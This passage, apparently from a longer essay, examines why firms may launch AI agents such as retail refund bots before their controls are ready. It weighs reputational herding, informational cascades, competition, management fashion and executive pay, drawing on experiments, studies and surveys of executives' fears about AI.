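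Much depends on which manager decides first. If everyone thought the rival's manager was 80% likely to be able, disagreeing with him would leave the other manager's reputation at 0.17 on average instead of 0.33. But his launch would also be better evidence. Even if her own test results were bad, launching would have a 65% chance of being right, and copying him would gain her company $160,000 on average. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a manager who defers to a respected rival is protecting herself or deferring because he probably knows better.

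The companies that go first, often technology firms, may also be a poor guide for everyone else. A technology firm with good logs and a tested off switch can be right to launch at a time when a retailer without them would be wrong to. Ottaviani and Sørensen considered the extreme case, in which one company's result has no bearing on another's. The second manager then learns nothing useful from the first decision, and she will copy it only if able managers still tend to have similar evidence. They doubted this would hold when the two decisions are unrelated. The closer a retailer is to this extreme, the less reason its manager has to copy a technology firm, even for the sake of her reputation.

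### Copied refusals

The example also works in reverse. Suppose the rival's manager gets bad evidence and waits, while the other manager gets good evidence. Waiting with him gives her 0.56 on average, and launching alone gives her 0.33, so she waits. If the possible gain were $1.4 million and the possible loss $1 million, launching would have been worth $200,000 on average, which her company forgoes because she copied his decision to wait.

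In the model, copying makes managers' decisions cluster but does not increase the total number of launches across many companies. If 1,000 pairs of managers all follow their own evidence, about 625 pairs agree and 375 disagree, and the 2,000 managers make about 1,000 launches. If the second manager in each pair always copies the first, every pair agrees, and there are still about 1,000 launches on average.

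Whether 1,000 launches is too many depends on the stakes. If a wrong launch loses $1.4 million and a right one gains $1 million, the second manager should launch only when both managers have good evidence. That would give about 810 launches, so copying produces about 190 too many. If a wrong launch loses $1 million and a right one gains $1.4 million, she should launch unless both have bad evidence. That would give about 1,190 launches, so copying produces about 190 too few. Reputational herding can therefore add to premature deployment where mistakes are expensive, but it also holds back agents where the benefits are large.

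Two things could make managers copy one decision more than the other. One is a shared opinion that favours one side. In the version with independent evidence and a starting chance of 55%, the second manager copies a launch but not a refusal, and at 45% she does the reverse. So if enthusiasm for AI has made most managers somewhat too optimistic about agents, copying will tend to spread launches, although the original mistake is the shared opinion.

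The other favours refusals. When both companies wait, nobody finds out whether launching would have worked, so the manager who copied a refusal can't be proved wrong. If she launches alone, everyone may see whether it works. With the same numbers, she gets 0.60 from joining an untested refusal and 0.56 from joining a launch with a visible result.

Fund managers seem to follow bad news more readily than good. *Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices* found that funds herded more strongly after analysts downgraded a stock than after they upgraded one, and that the effect was stronger among managers with greater career concerns. The paper attributes this to the criticism and lawsuits a manager risks by holding a losing stock. Since the mid-1990s, prices have moved when these managers traded together and then sharply reversed, which suggests that the managers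 overreacted. Selling a stock differs from declining to launch an AI agent, but in both cases the manager avoids a loss that others could blame on them.

A wave of launches in the same quarter is weak evidence of reputational herding, since competition or a better AI model could also produce it. A more useful test would follow Yan's and look at managers whose reputations had suddenly improved, for instance through an industry award. If managers launch early because they fear being wrong alone, these managers should become less likely to copy their rivals' decisions, whether to launch or to refuse. If they launch because customers are leaving for faster competitors, a better reputation should make little difference.

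## Fear of falling behind: competition or imitation

Suppose the head of customer service learns that three competing retailers have launched refund agents. She tells her superiors that the company is falling behind and asks to launch next month, before the engineers have finished the log.

She may be right that the launches have made a refund agent more valuable to her company, because shoppers who get their money back in a minute elsewhere will not put up with a five-day wait. Economists use the term strategic complementarity for cases like this, where adopting becomes more worthwhile for a firm when its competitors adopt. Or the agent's value may not have changed, but she now has better reason to think it works, since three other companies have presumably tested one and liked the results. Or she may fear looking incompetent as the only manager still waiting, which is the motive behind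 reputational herding.

*Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) sorts economic theories of herding into the same three groups. In the formula given earlier, T(b − pL) + K, competition changes the actual values of the benefit b and the lasting advantage K. Information changes the manager's estimates of the terms. Career pressure changes only what she personally stands to gain or lose, so it cannot make a premature launch a sound decision.

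Competition can justify an early launch. With $5 million at risk and no lasting advantage, launching six months early would cost the retailer $600,000 on average. But if each competitor with instant refunds will take customers worth $250,000 unless the retailer launches now too, the number of competitors matters. With two, launching now is still $100,000 worse than waiting. With three, it is $150,000 better, even without the log. Rivals' launches can also weaken the case for launching. If the shoppers who care most about speed have already left for good, a late refund agent will win few of them back.

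### How a cascade forms

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) explain how sensible people can end up copying each other solely because others' choices carry information. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* applies the simplest version of the second paper's model to an investment project. The model works in much the same way for the decision to deploy refund agents.

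Four retailers decide one after another whether to launch before their controls are ready. A launch gains $1 million if it is right and loses $1 million if it is wrong, and the odds are initially even. Each retailer runs its own tests, which are correct 65% of the time. Each can see what the earlier retailers decided, but not their test results. The managers care only about their companies, and when the odds are even, they follow their own tests.

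- Retailer A gets good results and launches, with a 65% chance of being right.
- Retailer B also gets good results. Together with A's launch, they raise the chance to 78%, and B launches.
- Retailer C gets bad results. It can work out that A and B both had good ones, because B would have waited otherwise. Two good results and one bad one leave a 65% chance that launching is right, so C launches against its own evidence.
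- Retailer D knows that C would have launched whatever its tests showed, so it learns nothing from C's decision. D is exactly where C was, and launches too.

Every later retailer will do the same, a pattern called an informational cascade. All the launches together contain only the information from two sets of tests, even though the industry looks unanimous. If launching is wrong, the sequence will still end with everyone launching 22% of the time. A hundred retailers that pooled their test results would make that mistake less than 1% of the time.

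Given what C knows, launching is worth $300,000 on average, so C's launch is not premature. The waste arises because D never learns of C's bad results. A cascade can therefore lead a whole industry to launch too early without any manager deciding badly, and changing how companies pay or promote their managers would not prevent it.

A cascade is also fragile. If a trade newspaper published C's bad results before D decided, a manager at D with bad results of her own would be back at even odds and would wait. Devenow and Welch point out that a little public information can reverse even a long-standing cascade, because the cascade is based on so little information.

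The basic model requires that firms see each other's actions but not each other's evidence, and that they have few actions to choose from. AI agents fit the first condition well, since companies announce launches and keep test results private. Whether they fit the second depends on how much companies disclose. If C launched with refunds capped at $20, D would notice C's doubts if it could see the cap, but not if it saw only a press release announcing an "AI agent".

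The model also assumes a fixed price. In a stock market, the first buyers push the price up, which leaves later buyers less reason to follow. Romano reports that flexible prices seem to discourage herding in laboratory experiments. A software supplier is unlikely to charge the fourth retailer more because three others have bought the same agent, so cascades may be more of a danger in buying AI agents than in share trading.

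The simplest cascade model, like the simplest model of reputational herding, fixes who goes first. Devenow and Welch describe a model by Zhang in which people choose when to act. The person with the best information moves first, and everyone else follows immediately. A burst of launches soon after one well-informed company moves would therefore fit a cascade.

### Telling the motives apart

Most real situations that invite herding also change people's payoffs directly, as Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, in *Herding with and without Payoff Externalities*, observe. A manager may have all three reasons at once and may not know which one moved her. But the reasons imply different reactions to the same news:

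| Reason to follow | Whose launches should matter | Would an owner respond? | What should weaken the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Firms that share her customers | Yes | Customers who cannot easily leave |
| Information | Firms like hers, even if they serve other customers | Yes | Seeing the other firms' test results, or having much better ones |
| Career pressure | Firms that her employers compare with hers | Much less | A secure job or reputation |

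A launch by a retailer on another continent is a useful test of why a manager becomes more willing to deploy an AI agent, because that retailer takes no customers from hers. If it sells similar goods under similar returns policies and its launch makes her more willing to deploy, competition can't be the reason. If the launch still affects her decision when she knows the retailer's full test results, information is an unlikely reason. Owners are the best test of career pressure, since nobody can dismiss them for being the only ones to wait.

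Ordinary adoption statistics cannot show whether firms are reacting to their rivals, because a better AI model could make firms launch at the same time even if they ignored each other. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly varying what firms believe about their rivals.

### Two experiments on beliefs about rivals

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. Between February and May 2025, about 3,080 firms estimated what share of companies of their size and industry were using AI or robotics. A randomly chosen half then learned the share found in the previous year's survey. Finally, all the firms forecast their competitors' adoption by 2027 and stated their own plans.

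Among firms that received no information, 93% underestimated their rivals' adoption, and the average guess was about 25 percentage points too low. Learning the true figure raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%.

Plans for AI changed little. The share planning to use predictive AI was 2.1 percentage points higher among the informed firms, and the share planning to use generative AI was 0.2 points lower. Either difference could easily be due to chance. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, which would be about as large as the effect on robotics.

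The robotics result is also uncertain. Because the study tested three technologies, the chance that at least one would show so strong a result by luck is as high as 8%. The effect was larger among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most (11.2 points, compared with 3.4 among the rest), as it should be if the result is real, but this gap could also be due to chance.

A second experiment, reported in *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), focused on AI. It used a European Central Bank survey of senior executives in twelve EU countries, conducted in November and December 2025, and the analysis covers 3,316 firms. A random half learned what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI, and what share had done so in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers then asked every firm how much of its total investment over the next twelve months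 would go to AI.

Informed firms expected to spend 10.13% of their investment on AI, compared with 8.33% for firms without the information. For a firm that invests $10 million a year, the difference is $180,000. It is very unlikely to be due to chance. Firms that had overestimated AI investment in their own country tended to lower their plans when they learned the actual figure, which makes it less likely that executives gave higher answers simply because someone had just mentioned AI.

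The researchers then separated the effects of the two figures. When a firm expected one more percentage point of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it raised its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. Expecting more investment in Germany, France and Italy had no significant effect.

Competition could explain this, since most firms compete mainly at home. Baumann and colleagues note that information could explain it as well, because a domestic firm works under similar laws and customs and so its choices are a better guide. Career pressure, which they don't consider, fits just as well, because a board in Lisbon is more likely to compare its chief executive with others in Portugal than with those in Germany. The same domestic firms may be a company's competitors, its best source of information and its board's basis for comparison, so the contrast between domestic and foreign firms can't separate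 the three explanations.

Comparing markets with more and less competition is more informative. In the EU study, a one-point rise in expected domestic investment raised a firm's own plans by 0.80 points where many firms shared the market and by 0.42 where a few dominated it. Competition would produce this pattern, but the 0.80 estimate is statistically weak. In the Italian study, the response for robotics was instead somewhat larger in concentrated markets, though that difference could be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that information must play some role. Together, the two studies suggest that competition and imitation both contribute, but they don't show how much each does.

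Both studies also found that the typical firm underestimated how much its rivals were using or investing in AI, which contradicts the common picture of executives acting on exaggerated ideas of what their rivals are doing.

### Why the results for AI differ

The two studies share several authors and a method, but only the later one found a significant effect on AI plans. Cullen and colleagues suggest that plans to use AI had less room to increase, because about half of the uninformed Italian firms already had them, compared with 38% for robotics. They doubt that this fully explains the result, and also suggest that firms are more cautious about following rivals into a technology that most of them are still trying out.

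Differences in the questions may matter more. The Italian firms learned a combined figure for AI and robotics, whereas the firms in the EU study learned a figure for AI alone. An Italian manufacturer that was told half its competitors used "robotics or AI" might well have thought of robots and changed only its plans for robots.

The studies also measured different things. The Italian firms stated whether they planned to use AI at all by 2027, whereas the firms in the EU study stated how much of their investment would go to it. A company that already has an AI budget can increase it, but the increase would not change whether the company counts as an AI user. In the EU study, 78% of the uninformed firms already expected to spend something on AI. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether a firm planned any AI investment, which is the measure closest to the Italian one, they found no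 significant effect, as in the Italian study.

The later date may also have contributed, since AI had at least another half-year to become established. The difference in samples may have mattered too, because more than half of the firms in the EU study had fewer than 15 employees, while the Italian survey excluded firms with fewer than 20. But we need not assume that firms' attitudes changed during 2025. The safest reading is that news about domestic rivals makes firms that already use AI, or plan to, spend more on it. It is still uncertain whether such news leads other firms to adopt AI.

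### German firms a year later

Both experiments measured plans, which participants could state without having to act on them. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) tracked what firms in a large German survey did over a year.

The experiment began in June 2024. *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), Menkhoff's registration of the trial, describes a plan to randomly assign about 6,000 firms to three equal groups. One group would receive no information, another would learn about recent studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, and the third would learn how many firms in its own industry used AI.

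Both kinds of information made firms more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity, but no more certain about it. A year later, firms that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI, provided the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This is the best evidence that such information changes companies' behavior as well as their survey answers.

This evidence mainly supports the information motive, since a higher opinion of the technology led firms to adopt it. Firms that became more optimistic but no more certain also had as much reason as before to run a pilot first. The evidence of competition is in prices. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many others in their industry used it, as a company might if it realised that its advantage was smaller than it had thought.

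The role of authority is an ambiguous sign of career pressure, because a person with a lot of authority may be a chief executive who answers to a board or an owner who answers to nobody. The simplest explanation for authority's role is that people can act on new beliefs only if they are in charge.

### Copying rivals' AI hiring

Investors may give companies another reason to follow their rivals. Masi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AI skill herding and capital investment*, measured how closely firms' demand for AI skills matched that of their peers, and linked this to the capital the firms attracted. Copying helped firms that had many employees with scientific and technical training and were close to centres of AI expertise, but copying alone did not reliably help. For a firm that normally attracts $1 million a year in equity, the estimated gain was about $630,000. A firm equally close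 to those centres but without the trained staff attracted about $510,000 less.

If investors do respond in this way, appearing to keep up is worth money to the company as well as to its managers. That gain belongs in K, and some launches that look premature to the staff handling refunds would be sound for shareholders. But the response would also favour visible steps, such as a job advertisement or a launch announcement, because investors cannot see an unfinished log.

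The evidence is too weak to support much of this argument. Masi and colleagues report that copying attracted capital when they measured it from job advertisements, but not when they measured it from employees' skills. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from the same team, reports the gain of $630,000 using a measure based on employees' skills. The two therefore conflict on whether investors reward the intention to hire or the skills themselves.

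Firms were not randomly assigned to copy their rivals, so any link between copying and raising money could have other explanations. A firm that expects to raise money may advertise for AI staff in advance, and investors may favour industries in which every firm happens to be hiring the same people. Hiring an AI engineer is also different from deploying an agent, and the engineer might even be the one who builds the controls.

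### From plans to launches

The experiments show that beliefs about rivals can change a firm's plans, since the firms that received the information were chosen at random. An explanation of early deployment based only on managers' careers is therefore incomplete. But none of the experiments varied what respondents personally had at stake, so the results don't rule out career pressure. An executive who raises the AI budget after learning about her competitors may be protecting her company, her job or both.

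Researchers could use the surveys to test this by comparing owners with hired managers at firms of the same size in the same industry. In the Italian survey, respondents at small and medium-sized firms were typically chief executives or owners who also managed the firm, and the European Central Bank records who owns each company. If owners and hired managers responded equally to news about their rivals, career pressure would explain little beyond competition and information. If hired managers responded much more strongly, that would be some of the best evidence yet for the first link in the chain, from career pressure to earlier launches.

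The results are weaker evidence about AI agents. The questions covered AI in general, and a firm could raise its AI spending by buying software that forecasts demand but takes no action. The questions also did not cover controls, so the extra $180,000 in the example above could pay for a hurried launch or for the log and access limits that would make a launch safe.

In the Italian figures, the share that firms received included companies that were only experimenting with the technology or planning to introduce it by the end of 2024. A manager who hears that half her competitors have "adopted" AI may picture agents paying refunds to real customers, when many of those competitors are running pilots or have not yet started. If she launches an agent to catch up, she may be the first in her industry to do so.

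## Fashionable technology and executive pay

A manager may feel that her company is behind without comparing it to any particular rival, because consultants, conference speakers and business magazines all describe what a modern company uses. Her superiors come across the same descriptions. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) offers a theory of how such descriptions take hold and why managers find them hard to ignore.

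### How a technique becomes fashionable

Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a passing, shared belief that some technique is at the forefront of management progress. Fashion setters, his term for consulting firms, management gurus, business publications and business schools, spread the belief. Managers may have invented most of the techniques themselves, but the fashion setters choose a few to promote. They warn that companies are performing worse than they should, then present each chosen technique as the best remedy, sometimes with no better evidence than that a few successful companies use it. IDC fits this description, since it sells advice on AI agents and describes waiting as a strategic concession.

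Managers have to respond to fashions in technique because the people who judge them often can't tell which technique works best. Shareholders, directors and employees expect a manager to run the company efficiently and to keep improving how she runs it. They can't easily check either, so they look at whether she uses the techniques that everyone believes are efficient and new. If she doesn't, they may withdraw their support. No technique can satisfy them for long, because a manager who keeps using the same one would seem to have stopped improving.

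The pressure to adopt fashionable technology differs from reputational herding, in which employers compare a manager with others who faced the same decision. A board that has read about AI agents may expect the company to launch one even if no competitor has. Fashion could therefore help explain why the first company in an industry launches early, which reputational herding cannot.

Quality circles, groups of workers who met to discuss improving quality, show how quickly a fashion can pass. By one estimate that Abrahamson cites, 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted them in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987.

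Abrahamson argues that managers are not merely gullible, because technical and economic changes open real gaps in performance that managers try to close. When foreign competition increases or customers become fussier about quality, managers want techniques that promise to improve it, and fashion setters influence which ones they choose. A retailer that takes five days to answer refund requests has a real problem, but fashion might explain why it buys an AI agent instead of hiring twenty more people.

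### Total quality management

If approval depends on appearances, a company should win approval by adopting a fashionable technique even when the technique does not raise profits. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested this on 100 of the largest American industrial companies. The techniques they studied were work teams, employee empowerment and total quality management (TQM), a company-wide effort to improve quality.

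They counted press articles that mentioned a company together with these techniques. One measure adjusted the count for company size, and another divided it by the company's total press coverage. Since a good publicity department could raise either figure, they also recorded whether the company had really introduced TQM. They relied on two other researchers, who had interviewed managers about what their companies were doing. Thirty-six of the 100 companies were counted as having introduced it.

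None of the three measures predicted improved financial performance over three to five years. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that company-wide profits are a crude test, and that data on single factories or defects might have shown a benefit.

The effect on reputation was clearer. *Fortune* magazine asks executives, directors and financial analysts to rate companies in their industry. Between 1991 and 1995, companies with TQM gained about 0.35 points more than others with the same starting rating, after allowing for size and financial performance. This moderate gain was about 40% of the standard deviation in ratings across companies. Raters considered companies associated with the fashionable techniques more innovative and better managed, but not financially sounder.

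Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose more at companies that had introduced TQM or that the press associated with the techniques. In two of the three periods tested, press coverage predicted pay even after Staw and Epstein controlled for whether the company really used TQM. Boards may therefore have relied partly on press coverage when setting pay.

Long-term pay, such as share grants and stock options, showed no such effect. Staw and Epstein argue that this is because companies usually tie long-term pay to performance, which the techniques had not improved.

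### Eight technologies

*Fashion waves in information systems research and practice*, a 2009 article, found that information systems also go through fashions. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) examined what companies and their chief executives gained from following them. Wang studied 109 large American companies from 1994 to 2003 and eight technologies or technology-based methods: e-commerce, data warehouses, groupware, knowledge management, customer relationship management, enterprise resource planning, business process re-engineering and software rented from application service providers. Each had been the subject of a technology fashion, a short-lived shared belief that a technology is new, efficient and at the forefront of practice.

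Wang measured how often the press mentioned a company together with a technology that was gaining popularity. He also used an annual survey to find out how much the company had budgeted for such technologies. The two measures gave different results:

| Outcome | Company's name appeared 1% more often with the technology | Company invested $1 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation, next year | 0.52% higher | 0.66 points higher on a ten-point scale |
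| Chief executive's salary and bonus, next year | About 0.27% higher | About $45,000 higher |
| Company's performance | No better or worse | Worse the next year, better by the third |

The reputation gain from press coverage appeared even when the company had not invested in the technology. The extra $45,000 did not depend on the company's performance. The chief executives in Staw and Epstein's sample received an average of $2.2 million in salary and bonus in 1995, so $45,000 would have been a raise of about 2%. These figures can apply only to small differences between companies, because at the same rate a $10 million investment would raise a company's reputation by 6.6 points on a ten-point scale, which is hardly possible.

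Companies gained no reputation from technologies that were past their peak in the press.

### Paid before the results

Executive pay rose in the year after the investment, while performance fell, so boards cannot have been rewarding results. A chief executive who left after two years would have kept the extra pay, and any recovery would have come under a successor. This supports the claim that executives can gain personally from a fashionable technology before anyone knows whether it works.

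Yet the companies that invested more than their peers were doing better by the third year. Most of the technologies became a normal part of work after the excitement faded, whereas companies abandoned quality circles. A board may have been right to reward a chief executive for a good investment before it paid off. If boards always waited for results, executives would have less reason to make investments that pay off slowly.

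Neither reading shows whether the investments were premature, because Wang compared companies that invested more with those that invested less, not with those that made the same investment later. A company that bought a new planning system in 1997 and was better off by 2000 might have gained even more by waiting a year for a version with fewer faults.

Extra pay that doesn't depend on results also gives executives more reason to invest than to rush the investment. Suppose a chief executive expects an extra $45,000 for a $1 million investment in AI agents. If the company waits a year to put controls in place, the extra pay comes a year later, which costs the executive about $2,000 at 5% interest. But if there is a one-in-three chance that boards will have lost interest by then, waiting costs $15,000 on average. This assumes that the extra pay disappears after the fashion peaks, as the gain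 in reputation did in Wang's study.

A short wait would probably have carried little such risk with AI so far. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that AI was mentioned in 1.5% of sentences about productivity in late 2022 and 15.6% in late 2025. Since the fashion is still growing after three years, it will probably last the ten weeks that the retailer's engineers need to finish the log.

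Managers' incentives also depend on what the board rewards. If the board pays managers more for investing in AI, spending on the log and the access limits would presumably count. If it responds to press coverage, managers have more reason to launch agents without them, because newspapers are much more likely to report a new agent than a new log.

### Whether fashion caused the higher pay

The causation could run the other way, or the investment and the higher pay could have a common cause. A board that expects good years ahead may approve a bigger technology budget this year and a higher salary the next. Measuring pay a year later does not rule this out. Staw and Epstein's test is stronger here because they controlled for the chief executive's earlier pay, the company's performance and the make-up of its board. They also checked whether journalists wrote more about the techniques at successful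 companies, and found little sign of it.

Company size is a further complication because large companies spend more on technology, appear in more articles and pay their chief executives more. In Staw and Epstein's study, size predicted pay far better than anything else they measured except earlier pay. The link between fashionable techniques and pay remained after they adjusted for size.

Technology might also raise executive pay for reasons unrelated to fashion. Brynjolfsson, Kim and Saint-Jacques (2015) found that companies that use information technology intensively pay their chief executives more. They suggest that technology may make a company's results more sensitive to the chief executive's decisions, as if the company were larger. It may also make the skills the job requires more general, and a chief executive with general skills can presumably get a better offer elsewhere. Either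 could explain why pay rose after real investment, but neither explains as well why it also rose with press mentions, which don't change the job.

Both samples also favoured survivors. Staw and Epstein chose companies that were among the largest in 1995 and looked back as far as 1990, so a company that introduced TQM in 1990 and then shrank badly would not be in the sample. Wang's companies had to appear on *Fortune*'s lists, so the gain by the third year may leave out companies that dropped off the lists because of a failed project. The choice of technologies is less of a problem, because Wang chose them for their popularity rather than their results.

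### AI on earnings calls

Recent studies of AI have looked mostly at share prices. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025), named for the practice of exaggerating a company's investment in AI, studied 721 American companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to 2024. It compared how much executives talked about AI when presenting quarterly results to investors with how many employees had jobs involving AI. Before 2019, a company's AI workforce grew faster in the two years after its executives began talking more about AI, but from 2019 on it did not.

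Investors nevertheless rewarded the talk at first. In updated figures, Li found that an increase of one standard deviation in AI talk went with a 0.2% higher share price over the three days around the call. Within a year, the gain had become a loss of 1.9%. A similar increase in the AI workforce had no immediate effect but went with a 9.3% gain over twelve months. The later loss is less certain than the early gain, because in the 2025 version of the paper only talk without hiring went with lower long-run returns.

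*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, found a similar early reward. Companies with a high risk of AI washing had unusually good returns in the three to six months after disclosure. Long-term institutional investors reduced their holdings in these companies. They spotted the exaggeration partly by visiting company sites.

A simpler comparison gives a different result. Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray* reports that an analyst at the data company FactSet found AI mentioned on a record 331 earnings calls in one autumn, and that these companies' shares gained less than those of companies that did not mention it. But companies that mention AI differ from the rest in many ways. Li's comparison is more reliable because it follows the same companies over time and accounts for events that affect a whole industry.

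Talk about AI is sometimes accompanied by investment. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* describes research in which companies whose executives spoke positively about AI had much higher investment growth by 2025. The largest technology companies accounted for much of that growth, and Li excludes the technology sector. He also counts only AI that companies develop themselves, so a retailer that bought its refund agent from a supplier would hardly appear in his figures for either talk or hiring.

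Li also compared the fifth of chief executives whose wealth depended most on the share price with the fifth whose wealth depended least. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, AI talk increased by about 0.9 standard deviations more at the first group's companies, but hiring differed little or not at all. A chief executive with $50 million in shares would gain $100,000 from a 0.2% rise, though only by selling before the price fell back. Companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of an offering of new shares, when investors rewarded it roughly seven times as strongly.

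These rewards do not require a launch. A chief executive who wants only the three-day gain can get it by talking about an agent that is still in testing, so exaggeration might reduce the pressure to deploy early. But a public promise creates a deadline. If investors ask about the refund agent next quarter, the head of customer service may have to launch it on a date she did not choose. Li did not measure whether this happens.

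### Whether AI is paying off

Early results for AI show a dip and rise similar to Wang's. Yu and colleagues found a J-curve in the profit margins of the largest American companies, which dip and then rise from companies with no AI to those with AI deeply embedded in the business. They found no difference in revenue per employee, and they do not claim that AI caused the pattern. The curve compares companies with different degrees of adoption, whereas Wang's dip and recovery happened over time, so it does not show that companies in the dip will recover.

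Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that AI had raised labour productivity, though the gains varied by sector. Boards that reward investment in AI may therefore be backing a technology that works, as many boards in Wang's study were.

### The missing test of pay

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether chief executives earn more after their companies invest in AI or appear in the press with it. Li's study examines the reverse, the effect of how executives are paid on how much they talk. In Fair Play Talks, Amit Batish, a senior director at Equilar, which tracks executive pay, says that companies are relying on experienced chief executives to lead them through the rise of AI, but this is an informed opinion rather than a tested finding. Some boards now include AI targets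 in pay plans, although the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes the practice as still limited.

To test the claim about premature deployment, researchers would need to know whether the controls were ready when each agent was launched, which Wang did not need to know. They would also need pay data for the managers who approved the launches, not just for chief executives. If managers who launched without a working log received larger raises than those who waited for one, boards would be rewarding haste. If the raises were the same, fashion could explain why companies want agents, but not why they launch them before the controls are ready.

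## What boards expect and what executives fear

Without data on how boards pay the managers who launch AI agents, the most direct evidence of career pressure comes from surveys that ask executives what they fear. Dataiku, which sells software for building and governing AI systems, hired Harris Poll to run two such surveys, reported in *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) and *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026). Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI, asked a similar question in *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). WRITER (2026), which sells a platform for AI agents, surveyed executives with a research agency. Tilo (2026), in *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns*, reports a poll by the consultancy ADAPTOVATE.

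| Survey | Respondents | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku, January–February 2025 | 504 chief executives in the US, Britain, France and Germany | They could lose their job within two years without measurable business gains from AI | 74% |
| Dataiku, February–March 2026 | 900 chief executives in eight countries | Their role is at risk without measurable gains from AI by the end of 2026 | 80% |
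| BCG, published January 2026 | 640 chief executives worldwide | Their job stability depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026 | 50% |
| WRITER, December 2025–January 2026 | The chief executives among 1,200 senior executives | They could lose their job if they fail to lead the company through the AI transition | 64% |
| ADAPTOVATE, published September 2026 | 300 senior executives at large US and Canadian firms | Their ability to scale AI already shapes their evaluation and job security | 83% |

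Sources give different figures for Dataiku's 2026 result. The headline of its press release gives 78%, and Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* treats that as the worldwide figure. The text of the release gives 80% worldwide and 81% in the United States, and Dataiku's summary, *Beyond Adoption* (2026), also gives 80%, with fuller wording of the question. The worldwide figure is therefore 80%. The release does not explain its headline, and its text uses 78% only for the share of American chief executives who give AI strategy a high priority. WRITER also published two figures for its own result, 64% in its press release and 61% on its download page, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026).

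Dataiku presents the change from 74% to 80% as a sharp increase in pressure, but its second survey added four countries, including Singapore, where the share was 86%, according to Frontier Enterprise's *6 in 7 Singapore CEOs say AI could cost them their job*. In the United States, where the figures are easier to compare, the share rose by only two points from the 79% reported for 2025 in *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs* (Mollman, 2025). Dataiku interviewed only 201 Americans in 2025, so that change could easily be due to chance. American boards do seem to have become more demanding. The share of chief executives there who said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI rose from 61% in 2025 to 72% a year later.

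ADAPTOVATE's 83% is the highest figure in the table, but it comes from the weakest statement. An executive whose bonus depends slightly on AI could agree with it without fearing for her job. In the same poll, 61% worried that failing to embed AI within two years could be fatal to the business. ADAPTOVATE concludes from the 22-point gap that executives are more nervous for themselves than for their firms. It reasons that a company can fall back on its data and customers, while an executive has only a résumé to rely on in a crowded job market. Executives may be more nervous for themselves, but the poll can't show it, because it compared a mild statement about the executive with an extreme one about the company.

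### Why AI ranks ninth

A different kind of survey suggests that AI is a minor worry for chief executives. BCG's *The CEO Insomnia Index* (2026) asked about 500 of them to rate, from 0 to 100, how stressful they expected eleven parts of their job to be over the next six months. Growth targets averaged 73.8, costs 64.0 and the board's expectations 62.1. Getting bottom-line value from AI came ninth, at 40.9. Only 28% felt high or very high urgency from stakeholders to produce that value within six months, though the share was 42% at larger companies.

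Sponsors' interests may explain part of the contrast. Dataiku and WRITER sell products that promise to make AI pay off and keep it under control, and a chief executive who fears for her job is a likely customer. A survey that finds widespread fear also gets more press coverage. BCG sells advice on AI too, so its finding that chief executives worry more about eight other things is more believable than a finding that AI is their main worry. A later BCG article still makes the result sound urgent, warning that the "AI grace period" is ending.

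But differences in sponsorship can't explain the whole gap, because it also appears between surveys with the same sponsor and within a single survey. BCG found that half of chief executives tie their job stability to AI, but 28% feel high urgency to deliver. In WRITER's survey, 64% feared losing their job, but only 38% reported high or crippling stress over AI strategy.

The main reason is probably that the alarming questions are about what would happen if the executive failed. Suppose a chief executive thinks she has a 10% chance of failing with AI, and that her board would be 50% likely to dismiss her if she did. She can truthfully say that failure would put her job at risk, although she sees only a 5% chance of losing it this way. Many chief executives seem confident, since 87% told Dataiku that they would stake their job on AI delivering results.

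The stress survey also asked about AI alongside ten other worries, whereas people answering a survey about AI have already spent several minutes thinking about it. The stress survey covered only the next six months and included companies with revenue as low as $100 million, while Dataiku's respondents all ran companies with more than $500 million. However, the ranking may understate the pressure, because a chief executive whose board expects growth and savings from AI may count the stress under growth, costs or the board's expectations. BCG's explanation is that boards have not yet built AI into the scorecards and reviews that decide what happens to a chief executive in the near term.

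The surveys therefore suggest that most chief executives at large companies think they could lose their jobs if they fail with AI, but that only a minority feel strong pressure to produce results from it soon.

### Boards that want to go faster

In March 2026, BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors for *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026). About 60% of the chief executives said their boards were rushing AI. More than half wanted their boards to better understand how far AI falls short of the headlines, and more than a third thought their boards overestimated how far it can replace human abilities. But three-quarters of the directors thought they knew at least as much about AI as their peers.

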